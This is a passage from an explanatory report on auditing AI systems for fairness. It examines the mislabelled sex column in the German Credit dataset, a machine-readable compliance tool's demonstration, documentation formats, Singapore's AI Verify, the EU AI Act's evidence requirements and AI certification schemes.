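Code 2 contains 201 good and 109 bad risks, the same numbers that researchers report for women. So 204 of the 310 "women" are single men, while the usual labels count all 92 single women as men. With sex labeled correctly, 59 of 198 women (29.8%) and 241 of 802 men (30.0%) were bad risks. The gap in bad-risk rates shrinks from 7.5 points to 0.2, and the ratio of good-risk rates is 0.996.

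The z-test did not reveal this, because its formula is the same whatever the auditor calls the groups. It detected a difference between borrowers with code 2 and everyone else. The UCI labels alone could have made an auditor suspicious, because they list none of the 310 women as single.

The mistake has persisted. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) reports that many studies kept extracting sex from this column years after the correction appeared. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) gives bad-risk rates of 35.2% for women and 27.7% for men, which are the usual wrong figures. The documentation page for fairml's *german.credit* describes a version for the R programming language with a ready-made "Gender" column and no marital status. Someone who starts from that version can't see the combined column that might have prompted a question.

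The codebook corrects the totals, but nobody can recover an individual borrower's sex from the combined column, as the UCI Machine Learning Repository states in its corrected edition. An auditor therefore can't measure how a model trained on this data treats women, whichever toolkit they use.

### A published test on the same data

*Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) uses the German Credit dataset to demonstrate software that runs fairness checks while a developer trains a model. Someone first writes a policy file in a format borrowed from cybersecurity. The file lists controls, each with a measure and a threshold. For each control, the software calculates the measure, compares it with the threshold and saves the result. The paper declares as an interest that Rodrigo Cilla Ugarte founded Venturalítica, the company that develops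 the software.

The demonstration had five controls, three on the data before training and two on the trained model:

| Stage | Control | Requirement | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Class imbalance | More than 0.20 | 0.429 | Pass |
| Data | Gender ratio | More than 0.80 | 0.818 | Pass |
| Data | Age ratio | More than 0.50 | 0.286 | Fail |
| Model | Accuracy | At least 0.70 | 0.795 | Pass |
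| Model | Gender demographic parity difference | Less than 0.10 | 0.012 | Pass |

Even for the simplest of these, class imbalance, the calculation doesn't match the description. Venturalitica's *Level 1*, a tutorial on the same controls, states that the smaller class should make up at least 20% of the dataset. Bad risks make up 30%, but the reported value is 0.429 because the code divides the smaller class by the larger (300/700). A threshold of 0.20 on that ratio corresponds to a share of 16.7%, so a dataset with 17% bad risks would pass the code's check but fail the written requirement.

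A more serious problem is that Cilla Ugarte and colleagues give two different ratios for the gender control. The reported result is 0.818, but their breakdown by group gives a "positive rate" of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men, and a ratio of 0.787. The control would have failed at 0.787. They present the breakdown as the detail an auditor needs to verify the result, but don't explain why the two ratios differ.

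The breakdown comes from using the faulty sex labels and counting bad risks as "positive". The software's documentation points to the source of the other figure, 0.818. Venturalitica's *Full Lifecycle*, a walkthrough of the same scenario, prints the same number and passes the entire sex-and-marital-status column as "gender". According to Venturalitica's *Column Binding*, the software also selects that column automatically if the user doesn't name one. The column has four codes, so the function receives four groups. *Group Fairness Metrics* describes a common way to reduce several groups to one ratio: take the smallest ratio between any two of them, which is the lowest rate divided by the highest. The share of good risks is lowest for code 1, at 30/50 = 0.600, and highest for code 3, at 402/548 = 0.734, so the ratio is 0.818.

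The "gender" control therefore almost certainly compared divorced or separated men with married or widowed men. The UCI labels would describe the people with code 3 as single men, so both groups are men under either codebook. The same 1,000 borrowers can produce six "gender" ratios, depending on the outcome and the grouping:

| Outcome counted | Sex, usual labels | Four codes | Sex, German codebook |
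|---|---|---|---|
| Good risk | 0.897 | 0.818 | 0.996 |
| Bad risk | 0.787 | 0.666 | 0.992 |

The pass at 0.818 was also fragile. There were only 50 divorced or separated men, and if one more of them had been a bad risk, the ratio would have dropped to 0.791. The 95% interval around 0.818 runs from 0.65 to 1.03.

A match to three decimal places is strong evidence for this explanation, but an auditor should still confirm it. To do so, the auditor needs the source code of the ratio function in the version that produced the table, the column the function received, the outcome it treated as favourable, and the number of people in each group. The saved results may not include all of this. According to Venturalitica's *API Reference* for version 0.5.0, each result contains the control's name and description, the measure, its value, the threshold, the comparison and whether the control passed, but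 has no field for group counts, the favourable outcome or a confidence interval.

### The age control

The age ratio of 0.286, which looks like by far the worst result, may come from comparing very small groups. Venturalitica describes this control as a ratio for "raw age", and the software received a column of ages in years, so it apparently treated each year of age as a separate group. Some of these groups must have been tiny, since the codebook's figures imply only 28 borrowers aged 60 to 64, an average of fewer than six for each year. If two of seven borrowers of one age were good risks, and all the borrowers of another age were, the ratio would be 0.286. Comparing the best and worst of dozens of small groups is likely to produce a low ratio even if age has no effect.

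With the codebook's five age bands, the lowest share of good risks is 0.579, for borrowers aged 25 or under, and the highest is 0.750, for those aged 60 to 64. The ratio is 0.77, which passes the threshold of 0.50 but would fail the threshold of 0.80 that the same policy applies to gender.

The threshold needs as much explanation as the measure. For gender, the policy file cites the four-fifths rule, but that is a US employment rule and Cilla Ugarte and colleagues have a European lender in mind. For age, the tutorial has a compliance officer set the threshold at 0.50 and gives no reason for treating age more leniently. The comparison sign can also matter. The sample policy in the paper accepts a ratio of exactly 0.80, while the results table requires more than 0.80. A tool that recommends 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women would pass under the sample policy and fail under the table.

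### What reweighting achieved

The software can stop training when a control fails, but in this demonstration training went ahead and the software opened a repair item for age. The developers then tried to reduce the gender gap by reweighting, which means giving some borrowers more influence on the model than others. The weight for a borrower in group $g$ with outcome $y$ is

$$w_{g,y}=\frac{P(g)\,P(y)}{P(g,y)}$$

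Each borrower's weight is the share of borrowers who would have that borrower's combination of group and outcome if the two were unrelated, divided by the share who actually have it. With the usual sex labels, "women" who were good risks get a weight of 1.08, and "women" who were bad risks get 0.85. "Men" who were good risks get 0.97, and "men" who were bad risks get 1.08. After weighting, the share of bad risks is 30% in both groups.

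Cilla Ugarte and colleagues report that the gender difference in predictions "dropped to 0.012" while accuracy "held at 0.795". They give neither figure for a model without reweighting, so readers can't tell whether there was an improvement or how large it was. The faulty column also makes it doubtful that 0.012 measures a difference between women and men.

The result is also imprecise. Venturalitica's walkthrough sets aside 20% of the data for testing, and its accuracy of 0.795 is consistent with 159 correct predictions out of 200. A test set of that size would include about 62 "women". If the model classed roughly 80% of people as good risks, the margin of error on the difference of 0.012 would be about ±0.12, so the true difference could easily exceed the limit of 0.10.

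Neither model control is hard to pass. On the full dataset, a model that classed everybody as a good risk would pass both, with an accuracy of 0.70 and a gender difference of zero. It would also be useless to a bank. In the UCI Machine Learning Repository's cost table, accepting a bad risk costs five times as much as rejecting a good one, so accepting all 1,000 borrowers costs 1,500 units and rejecting them all costs 700. The policy also has no control for how the model treats different ages, although the age control was the only one that failed on the data.

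### What a finding has to record

The difference between younger and older borrowers is better supported than anything the audit found about gender. Written so that another person could check it, the finding might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | 110 of 190 borrowers aged 25 or under were good risks (0.579), against 590 of 810 older borrowers (0.728); ratio 0.795 |
| Favourable outcome | Loan repaid as agreed; a recorded outcome, not a model's prediction |
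| Reference group | Borrowers over 25 |
| Data and split | All 1,000 rows, with bad risks overrepresented; no test set, because there is no model |
| Threshold and source | 0.80, from US employment guidelines; no legal force for this bank |
| Small groups | The codebook's four older bands merged, because two of them have fewer than 30 people; nobody left out |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval 0.70 to 0.90; z = 4.0 |
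| Software | Library and version, the script, and a digital fingerprint of the data file |

For a trained model, the entry on data would also have to state which rows the developers used for training and which for testing, and how they divided them. If some people have no recorded group, the finding should include a count of them. An auditor who tried several age limits before settling on 25 should disclose that, since trying enough limits will usually turn up a gap at one of them.

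The software version matters because the output of the German Credit demonstration differs between pages of Venturalítica's documentation. The *60-Second Quickstart* shows two of three controls passing, while the package page for version 0.6.10 shows all three passing. Either the software changed or one of the pages is out of date, and a result without a version number wouldn't help anyone find out which. The age disparity also differs within the quickstart page, where it is 0.36 in a sample compliance document but 0.286 in the results.

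The finding should also list any control that didn't run. According to Venturalitica's *Policy Authoring Guide*, the software by default silently skips controls whose inputs are missing. If a developer forgets to supply the model's predictions, the controls on the model don't appear in the results, and the remaining ones can all pass.

The auditor can report that borrowers aged 25 or under had a clearly worse repayment record than older borrowers, because chance is a poor explanation for a gap with a z of 4.0. The auditor should add that the data doesn't establish a ratio below four-fifths, because the interval for the ratio includes 0.80.

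## What documents does an audit leave, and how much can code fill in?

The finding about younger borrowers fits in one table, but an auditor would rarely deliver only that table. Someone who wants to reuse the data also needs a description of the dataset, a buyer needs a description of the model, and a certifier needs an argument for why the finding matters. Researchers and companies have designed a document for each of these readers.

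### Four kinds of document

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed **datasheets for datasets** in 2018. A datasheet lists a dataset's purpose, contents, collection and processing methods, recommended uses, and who distributes and maintains it. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed **model cards**, which list a trained model's version, intended uses, testing conditions, and limitations.

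At about the same time, IBM researchers proposed **FactSheets** for AI services that customers use without seeing the data or the model. They took the phrase "supplier's declaration of conformity" from product safety, so even a thorough FactSheet is the supplier's own declaration, not a certificate.

**Assurance cases** are older and come from industries such as nuclear power and railways. A case consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that connects the two. For the résumé tool, it might look like this:

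- **Claim:** at this employer, the tool does not put Black applicants at a substantial disadvantage.
- **Evidence:** last year's selection rates by race, with confidence intervals and the version of the model.
- **Argument:** the employer still uses that version, this year's applicants resemble last year's, recruiters follow the tool's recommendations, and a ratio above 0.8 is acceptable for these jobs.

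If recruiters open only the first page of candidates, the selection rates are still correct but no longer support the claim. The other three documents can be accurate and still not support any conclusion about harm. I expect the assurance case to be the most useful to a certifier, but it is also the hardest to automate.

| Document | Main reader | What functions can generate | What people must write |
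|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Someone deciding whether to use a dataset | Row counts, missing values, group sizes, a hash of the file | Why and how they collected the data, what each code means, uses to avoid |
| Model card | A developer or buyer deciding whether a model suits a task | Version, settings, performance and gaps by group | Intended use, choice of groups and measures, limitations |
| FactSheet | A customer of an AI service | Test results, versions of software components | What the supplier vouches for, and under what conditions |
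| Assurance case | A certifier, regulator or court | The measurements, logs and hashes that serve as evidence | The claim, the argument, and why the remaining risk is acceptable |

A hash is a short string computed from a file. If anyone alters the file, the hash changes, so an auditor can use it to check that two people have the same data, but not that the data is right. For German Credit, a script would correctly count 310 rows with code 2 and produce a valid hash, but the datasheet would still be wrong if its author copied the usual label for that code.

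Some laws prescribe documents of their own, such as the EU's technical documentation and New York's audit summaries.

### How completely do people fill them in?

People who document datasets mostly fill in the easy parts. In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025) checked 100 popular datasets on four public sites against a list based largely on datasheets. They first presented the work in 2023, so the pages they checked are somewhat older than the 2025 paper. The pages gave the number of rows or other items for 90% of the datasets, but listed uses to avoid for only 2%. Of the 38 datasets about people, two had information on consent. None of the 100 pages had an erratum, which would warn users about a mistake like the one in German Credit.

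The documentation that comes with a dataset depends heavily on the website that hosts it. All 25 datasets on Kaggle and all 25 on OpenML came with summary statistics, and none of the 25 on Hugging Face did. Rondina and colleagues attribute such patterns to the fields that each site builds into its pages. This is good evidence that automation works for things a computer can count, but a site can't compute whether the people in a dataset consented.

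Model cards have similar gaps. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, read 100 model cards on Hugging Face. Over 90% covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics. Roughly 60% covered bias and fairness, though often only superficially, and about 20% covered interpretability.

A much larger study, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), gives more dramatic figures, which need careful interpretation. The study used a free tool to compile an "AI bill of materials", a machine-readable list of what went into a model, from the public pages of each of 97,940 models.

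| Field | Share of files that contain it |
|---|---|
| Name and version | 100% |
| Licence | 73% |
| Datasets | 39% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Safety risk assessment | 10% |
| Intended use | 0% |
| Evaluation metric | 0% |

The last row is hard to believe, given that over 90% of the cards in the smaller study covered evaluation metrics. The two samples probably don't differ that much, so it is more likely that the tool often misses what developers wrote. Mamirov and colleagues found information about usage under 97 different headings, and a program that looks for one heading will miss the other 96. The zero for intended use is therefore weak evidence that developers leave it out.

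Filled fields can mislead too. Nearly every file had a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions contained more than placeholder text. The tool also scores each file for completeness, and the lowest score was 46.6 out of 100. A fifth of the marks are for four fields that every file had, which describe the file itself, such as its format and serial number. Erfan and colleagues rightly warn users not to assume that such a file is complete just because it exists.

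*Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) reports only a weak positive correlation between how comprehensive a model card is and how well the model performs, so a complete card doesn't guarantee a good model. Documentation can also decline. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that transparency about foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products build, fell in 2025 after rising the year before.

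These studies provide little direct evidence about credit or hiring systems. About 84% of the models in the largest study generate text, and a vendor may give its FactSheet only to customers. Counting filled fields wouldn't show whether an assurance case is complete, because an author can omit a step of the argument without leaving a blank.

### The case for automatic reports

Sokol and colleagues object to manual documents partly because someone with a deep understanding of the system has to write them. That person may have left the company by the time an auditor asks, so it is often impossible to document an existing system. A toolkit can compute group sizes and error rates for a ten-year-old model as easily as for a new one. For these figures, Sokol and colleagues are right that software is faster and less prone to error.

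They also want to remove subjectivity, which is harder because, as they acknowledge, some fairness measures conflict. Suppose 60 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants are qualified, and a tool recommends exactly those 100 people. It makes no errors, so it satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds. But its impact ratio is 40/60 = 0.67, below four-fifths. To equalize the selection rates, it would have to recommend unqualified women or reject qualified men.

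Readers have to choose between the results if a report prints both, and they can't see that anyone made a choice if it prints only one measure. At best, a generated report can record who chose the measure, when and why.

Unlike an error rate, a statement of intended use is also a commitment. If a vendor writes that a model is for ranking warehouse applicants and not for dismissing staff, a customer can hold the vendor to that. Researchers now use language models to draft such text, as in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026). This could save a lot of time where developers have already described the use elsewhere. But if nobody has decided what the model is for, a fluent draft is worse than a blank, because an auditor who sees a blank at least knows what to ask.

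### AI Verify: Singapore's report generator

AI Verify, a toolkit backed by Singapore's government, combines both kinds of content. The government launched it as a pilot in May 2022 and released the code in June 2023. According to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, a new version of the testing framework, which also covers generative AI, followed in May 2025. The software is now at version 2.0.

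The user supplies a model, a test dataset and answers to checklists. AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features* lists technical tests of three kinds:

- **Fairness:** compare error rates and similar measures between groups.
- **Explainability:** estimate how much each feature affects the predictions.
- **Robustness:** alter the test data and see how far accuracy falls.

The page lists eight fairness measures, but they amount to four because they form complementary pairs, such as the false negative rate and the true positive rate. None of the eight is a selection rate, so an employer who needs an impact ratio would have to look for it in the toolkit's separate Veritas fairness tests or in a plug-in.

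The process checks cover what the tests can't measure. Each check in the *AI Verify Testing Framework* lists an outcome, a process for achieving it, and the evidence a company should hold. For one check, the outcome is that the company can trace a decision to its source, the process is to link the model's results back to the model and its source code, and the evidence is internal documentation of this link. The company then ticks "yes", "no" or "N/A" and can add an explanation. The foundation's website lists 106 checks, while the toolkit's documentation refers to 85, perhaps because the larger number includes checks for generative AI. A reader of a report needs to know which list the company used.

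The software combines the test results and answers into a report. Users can start from a standard template or lay out their own pages. AI Verify Foundation's *How It Works* explains that the layout determines which tests and checks they need to complete. A company could therefore design a report that leaves out the test it expects to do badly on.

AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit Summary Report* (2023), from an earlier version of the toolkit, is a mock report on an imaginary company's credit-risk model. Its summary page lists all three technical tests as "successfully run", which only means that the software finished them. In the robustness test, accuracy fell from 50% to 26%. The company answered "yes" to 32 of the 85 process checks, "no" to 29 and "not applicable" to 24.

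On the fairness pages, the company admits that it has no full strategy for choosing fairness measures and has not fully defined its sensitive features. The next page reports results for two measures and one sensitive feature, gender, though the model's inputs also include race and age. The text beside the chart of inputs discusses whether to share them with stakeholders, but not why a credit model uses race.

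The figures also conflict. One of the two measures is the false discovery rate, the share of predictions of a given class that are wrong. The scale of its chart ends at 0.3 for both classes and both genders, so at least 70% of the predictions should be correct, but the robustness page gives an accuracy of 50%. The two tests may have used different rows, or one of the calculations may be wrong. This report is a mock-up, but an auditor who found the same conflict in a real one would need to ask about it.

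An AI Verify report doesn't certify the system it covers. MDDI's *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* states that AI Verify sets no ethical standards and does not guarantee that a tested system is free from risks or biases. In the mock report, the company decides whether a gap between groups is acceptable. A company that tests itself this way could at most issue a declaration. An outside auditor can use the same framework to check a client's answers, which makes them more credible but doesn't turn the report into a certificate.

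The results can be used in other documents, though. The Dutch interior ministry (MinBZK) considered using the toolkit, and its *AI Verify technical tests* notes that the tests return structured data that a program can put into a system card, which is like a model card but covers a whole system. The same document warns that a result depends on how the plug-in's developer wrote the test. The system card should therefore name the plug-in and its version.

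In October 2026, Singapore added a scheme that accredits testing firms. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports that the first five firms include PwC Singapore and Resaro, and that each accreditation covers specific kinds of testing and lasts one year. This helps a company find a competent tester, but the accreditation doesn't extend to the systems the firm tests.

### Writing the rule and the result in one format

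An AI Verify report is mainly for people to read. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues want evidence that software can also read, so that a regulator could check many systems without opening each report. Commercial AI governance platforms already produce evidence, but each uses its own format, so the researchers chose the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), a format for security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A control is a requirement that someone can check, such as "administrators must use two-factor login". FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, requires OSCAL.

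OSCAL already has standard files for the main stages of an assessment, from a catalogue of controls to the results and a plan for repairing failures. It lacked places for some of what a fairness check needs, so Cilla Ugarte and colleagues added 16 properties:

| Question | Added properties |
|---|---|
| What is the test? | Measure; comparison sign; threshold |
| How should the software or assessor apply it? | Severity; stage of the system's life; response to failure; automatic or manual evaluation; time window; target (dataset, model or system) |
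| What does it belong to? | Identifiers for the risk, its treatment, the company's policy and its objective |
| Why is the limit acceptable? | Criterion for accepting the remaining risk; justification of the threshold; record of consulting stakeholders |

People have to supply the content of all 16. The extension automates the checking. People still make the judgements, but the extension gives these a fixed place in the file, so an auditor can see when a reason is missing. For example, the missing reason for the German Credit tutorial's age threshold would go in the property for justifying a threshold.

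The software has three layers. The policy layer is the file of controls, which the company stores alongside the model's code to track changes. The evidence layer runs during training and records seven kinds of information, including hashes of the data and the trained model, the versions of software packages, and the library functions that the training script called. The enforcement layer calculates each measure and compares it with the threshold. If the measure fails, the layer logs the failure, issues a warning or stops the training, depending on the policy.

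The age control from the credit-scoring demonstration passes through these layers as follows:

1. A compliance officer writes the rule that the age ratio must exceed 0.50 before training.
2. The software calculates a ratio of 0.286 and saves it as an "observation".
3. It compares the two numbers and records a "finding" that the data does not satisfy the control.
4. It creates a "risk" entry with the measure, the value, the threshold and the comparison sign.
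5. It opens an item in a "Plan of Action and Milestones", linked to that risk.

An auditor can follow the links from the rule to the repair or back, which is an improvement on a slide that says "bias testing complete". The item stayed open because the developers' reweighting targeted gender. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues leave age for a later cycle, before the system goes on the market. They don't mention an owner or a deadline for the repair, so the "milestones" are missing from their account.

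Errors also pass along the chain unchanged. If the low age ratio is mostly a product of tiny groups, developers who act on the open item will repair the wrong thing. The file still passed validation against NIST's official schema, because a schema checks whether the fields have the right form, not whether a ratio compares sensible groups.

If the company records a hash of the trained model during the audit, an inspector can later check whether the model in use has the same hash. But the software stores its evidence on the company's own machine, so a developer could run the check ten times with different settings and hand over only the run that passed. The auditor therefore needs a record of every run, preferably one that the company can't edit.

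Cilla Ugarte and colleagues also tried the software on a medical model that labels anatomical structures in CT scans. They report that the run produced 37 rows of results, but they don't give the values. Along with the credit example, this shows the software can produce the files for two very different models. Neither test involved an outside auditor, so we don't know whether the files would save auditors time or lead to better decisions.

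They also say that the software covers only evidence from before a system goes on the market. Monitoring in use would need a separate layer, which they describe but haven't built. They haven't tested the software on language models or recommender systems, and it doesn't cover a company's organisational duties under EU law. Regulators would also have to recognise the format before a company could rely on it. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) goes further and proposes that software issue a signed permit when a system's scores clear a regulator's thresholds, but someone would still have to set those thresholds.

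OSCAL programs ignore properties they don't recognise, so an older program can open the extended file without an error. But it would skip the threshold and the reason for it, and its user might never learn that they were there. People without an OSCAL program are even worse off. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues accept that their files are for engineers and regulators, and that the public would need a separate version in ordinary language. Someone would have to write that version for a rejected borrower and keep it consistent with the file.

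## What do laws and certifiers accept as evidence?

The European Union's AI Act will make some of this paperwork compulsory. The Act became law in 2024 and imposes heavy duties for "high-risk" systems, including tools that filter job applications or assess people's creditworthiness. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. An employer or bank that uses someone else's system is a "deployer" and has fewer duties.

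From December 2027, providers of hiring and credit systems will have to show that they meet Articles 9 to 15 of the EU AI Act. The articles set no maximum error rate or minimum impact ratio, so providers must choose their own measures and limits and be able to defend them.

### Where a toolkit's output could fit

| Article | What the provider must do | What a toolkit can supply |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identify and reduce risks; test against measures and limits set beforehand | Test results |
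| 10, data | Examine the data for possible bias; use data that represents the people concerned | Group sizes, outcome rates by group, missing values |
| 11, documentation | Complete the technical file before sale and keep it current | Tables and charts |
| 12, record-keeping | Build the system so that it logs events while in use | Nothing |
| 13, information for deployers | State the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups | Accuracy by group |
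| 14, human oversight | Let people understand, override and stop the system | Explanations of predictions |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level of each, and declare the accuracy | Accuracy and robustness tests |

The EU amended the Act in July 2026, so auditors should work from a current text such as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks additions in green and deletions in red.

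Article 9 requires providers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". This rules out choosing the fairness measure after seeing the results, as an auditor could have done in the census demonstration. A policy file with a tracked history, like the one in the German Credit demonstration, could help prove that the provider set the limit before seeing the result.

Fairness measurements on data belong mainly under Article 10. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues place their three data controls there, including the gender ratio that passed at 0.818. But providers must also make their data as free of errors as they can, and nobody can tell from the German Credit file which borrowers were women. A lender that submitted this result would be documenting that it had examined the wrong groups for bias.

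Cilla Ugarte and colleagues assign their two model controls to Article 15. That is right for accuracy, but the gender difference in predictions fits better in Annex IV, which sets the contents of the technical file. For a predictive system, the parts of Annex IV closest to a toolkit's output are:

- where the training data came from, and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned it;
- how the provider tested the system, on which data, and with which measures of accuracy, robustness and "potentially discriminatory impacts";
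- test logs and test reports, "dated and signed by the responsible persons";
- the system's accuracy for particular groups of people as well as overall;
- why the performance measures are appropriate for this system.

A script can produce the logs and the accuracy figures, but a person has to justify the measures and sign the report. These test logs don't satisfy Article 12, which covers what the system records in use. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the 2026 amendments simplify documentation duties for small and medium-sized companies and for "small mid-caps", which are somewhat larger.

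Measuring bias usually requires group labels, and EU data protection law restricts the use of sensitive labels such as ethnicity and health. The EU AI Act originally let providers of high-risk systems process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the 2026 amendments extend the legal basis for some of this processing. An auditor still has to check that the company was entitled to use the labels.

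### Most providers assess themselves

For hiring and credit systems, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. It checks that its quality management system meets Article 17, that the technical file shows compliance, and that its development process and monitoring plan match the file. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark.

The provider can sell the system without first showing the evidence to any outsider, although national authorities can demand the file later. ISO/IEC calls this a declaration rather than a certification. An employer who sees a CE mark on a résumé tool will therefore know that the vendor vouches for it, but not whether anyone else has checked it.

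Outside assessors have a larger role for other systems. A "notified body" is an organisation that a national authority designates to carry out conformity assessments. Providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, need one unless they have fully applied the relevant European standards. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the existing assessment for those products, which often involves a notified body too.

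The EU's rules for biometric systems show what evidence it considers adequate for an outside assessor, called a notified body. The notified body examines the technical file and, if necessary, gets full access to the provider's training and test data, through an API if appropriate. It must run its own tests if the provider's don't satisfy it. This goes further than the approach of Lam and colleagues, in which the auditor mainly verifies tests the company has run. An employer who wants the EU's level of scrutiny for a résumé tool must arrange it by contract or look for a voluntary certificate.

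### What "presumption of conformity" means

Providers can't easily tell what an "appropriate" level of accuracy is, and European standards should define such terms more precisely. The Commission, the EU's executive, requests a standard from bodies such as CEN and CENELEC. It reviews the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, as it explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman. The standard is then "harmonised", and authorities must presume that a provider who follows it complies with the law.

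The European Commission's request for AI standards limits this presumption to the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 that a standard covers, so a provider who follows a standard on logging gains no presumption about bias. An authority can also rebut the presumption with evidence that a system doesn't comply. Providers can ignore the standards, but then they have to justify their own solution to each requirement.

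So far the presumption helps very little with measurements. The first harmonised standard under the Act, EN 18286, covers quality management. It took legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that the standard mainly supports compliance with Article 17, on how a provider organises its work. A company could follow EN 18286 in full and still have to prove by other means that it examined its data for bias and that its model is accurate enough.

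The Commission also requested standards on other topics, including data, accuracy and conformity assessment. No standard on bias or conformity assessment appears to have been listed in the Official Journal by early December 2026. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026) shows that the planned standard on logging was still a draft in July.

The way these bodies write standards has also drawn criticism. In November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to ensure that they are more open about the process, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The public has a strong interest in this openness because a standard on bias could determine which gaps between groups a provider must measure, and perhaps how large those gaps may be.

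Delays to the standards were a main reason for the Digital Omnibus, the amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the date when the duties begin for hiring and credit systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. For high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The duties will not apply to most tools already on the market by then unless someone significantly changes their design. A missing technical file in December 2026 is not yet a breach, but a provider who wants to sell a new hiring tool in 2028 should already be keeping its test records.

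### Why a management certificate says little about error rates

Many companies will show customers a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and routines through which a company controls its use of AI. A certifier checks, for instance, whether the company assesses risks, reviews performance and corrects problems. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certifiers, such as the competence of their auditors, but contains no test for a model.

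Suppose two vendors of résumé tools both hold this certificate. Every quarter, each vendor measures what share of qualified women its tool screens out, records the result and has a manager review it. The first vendor's tool screens out 5% and the second's 30%. Both management systems can conform to the standard if the second vendor has set itself a lenient limit and stays within it.

Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026) likewise point out in *CEDAR-42001* that, for vehicles and robots, conformity with ISO/IEC 42001 does not validate the technical safety of the system a company manages. They broke the standard down into 159 audit questions and applied them to an invented operator of self-driving vehicles. Of the resulting audit entries, 89.9% conformed. They then scored how well the company carried out each practice, for example whether it monitored and improved the practice. Only 34.3% of the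 conforming entries reached their level for high assurance.

That second figure ranged from 22.4% to 46.2% under other definitions, and the researchers invented the company and wrote the scoring rules themselves. The exercise shows that practices of very different quality can pass. It can't show how often this happens in real companies, and even a high score would not be an error rate.

Unlike a one-off test, a management certificate gives customers some reason to believe that the vendor will repeat its tests after retraining the model. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues called ISO/IEC 42001 certification the strongest available sign of due diligence, but they wrote before EN 18286 took effect. EN 18286 has legal force for Article 17, which ISO/IEC 42001 lacks.

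### Two schemes that test the model

A few voluntary schemes examine the AI system itself. Researchers worked on one with the Swiss certifier CertX and presented it at a 2024 symposium on AI assessment. *AI Assessment in Practice*, by Forster, Schilling and colleagues, describes how it works. The Austrian testing company TÜV AUSTRIA runs another with Johannes Kepler University Linz. Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for TÜV AUSTRIA or its joint venture, set out the scheme's methods in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*.

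| | CertX scheme | TÜV AUSTRIA scheme |
|---|---|---|
| What it examines | Human oversight, transparency, reliability, safety, security | Software security, data and model, ethics and data protection |
| Who does the testing | The developer or the certifier can run the same automated tests | Auditors read documents, interview staff and inspect the model |
| Data | In trials, images of skin lesions and of vehicles on building sites | A random sample from the system's intended use, separate from the training data |
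| Fairness | Planned for a later version | The client must set a measure and a limit in advance |
| Certificates | None reported | No number published |

The CertX scheme is a rare case of certification built around toolkits. It has 139 objectives and 260 "means of compliance", the procedures, documents or tests that satisfy the objectives. One objective requires the applicant to choose performance measures, justify the choice, and state the results it expects on its training and test data. The researchers reviewed 95 technical methods and tried out 50. They relied mainly on five toolkits: captum, Alibi and AIX360 for explanations, ART for resistance to attacks, and UQ360 for uncertainty. Whenever a developer changes the model's code or data, the software retrains the model and reruns the tests.

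None of these five is among the fairness toolkits that an auditor of a hiring tool would use first. Forster and colleagues postponed fairness partly because researchers don't agree on how to measure it, so the scheme in this form couldn't certify that a résumé tool treats groups fairly. They also note that developers built fairness toolkits largely without regard to regulation, so it's unclear whether the toolkits are suitable for assessing compliance. The two trials show that the software runs on real image models, but Forster and colleagues don't report whether it detected a defective one or whether two assessors would reach the same verdict.

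TÜV AUSTRIA's scheme is further along, and its auditors have examined several systems already in use. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023) describes the certificate as the first on the market to cover the quality of the finished product as well as its development. According to TÜV AUSTRIA, the certificate lasts three years, with a monitoring audit every year, and is available only for models that learn from labelled examples. Most hiring and credit models learn this way.

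*Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) notes that the scheme's full catalogue of criteria is not public, so other auditors can't apply it. Schweighofer and colleagues state that the scheme is not accredited and doesn't count as a notified body's assessment under the AI Act.

In October 2024, the German testing company TÜV SÜD issued its first certificate under the IEEE CertifAIEd ethics scheme to the logistics startup Digicust, according to Euro Security's *TÜV SÜD issues certificate for ethically responsible Artificial Intelligence applications to Digicust* (2024). A buyer who sees the word "certified" should ask which scheme, which version of the system, and which tests it refers to.

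### From a sample to a guarantee

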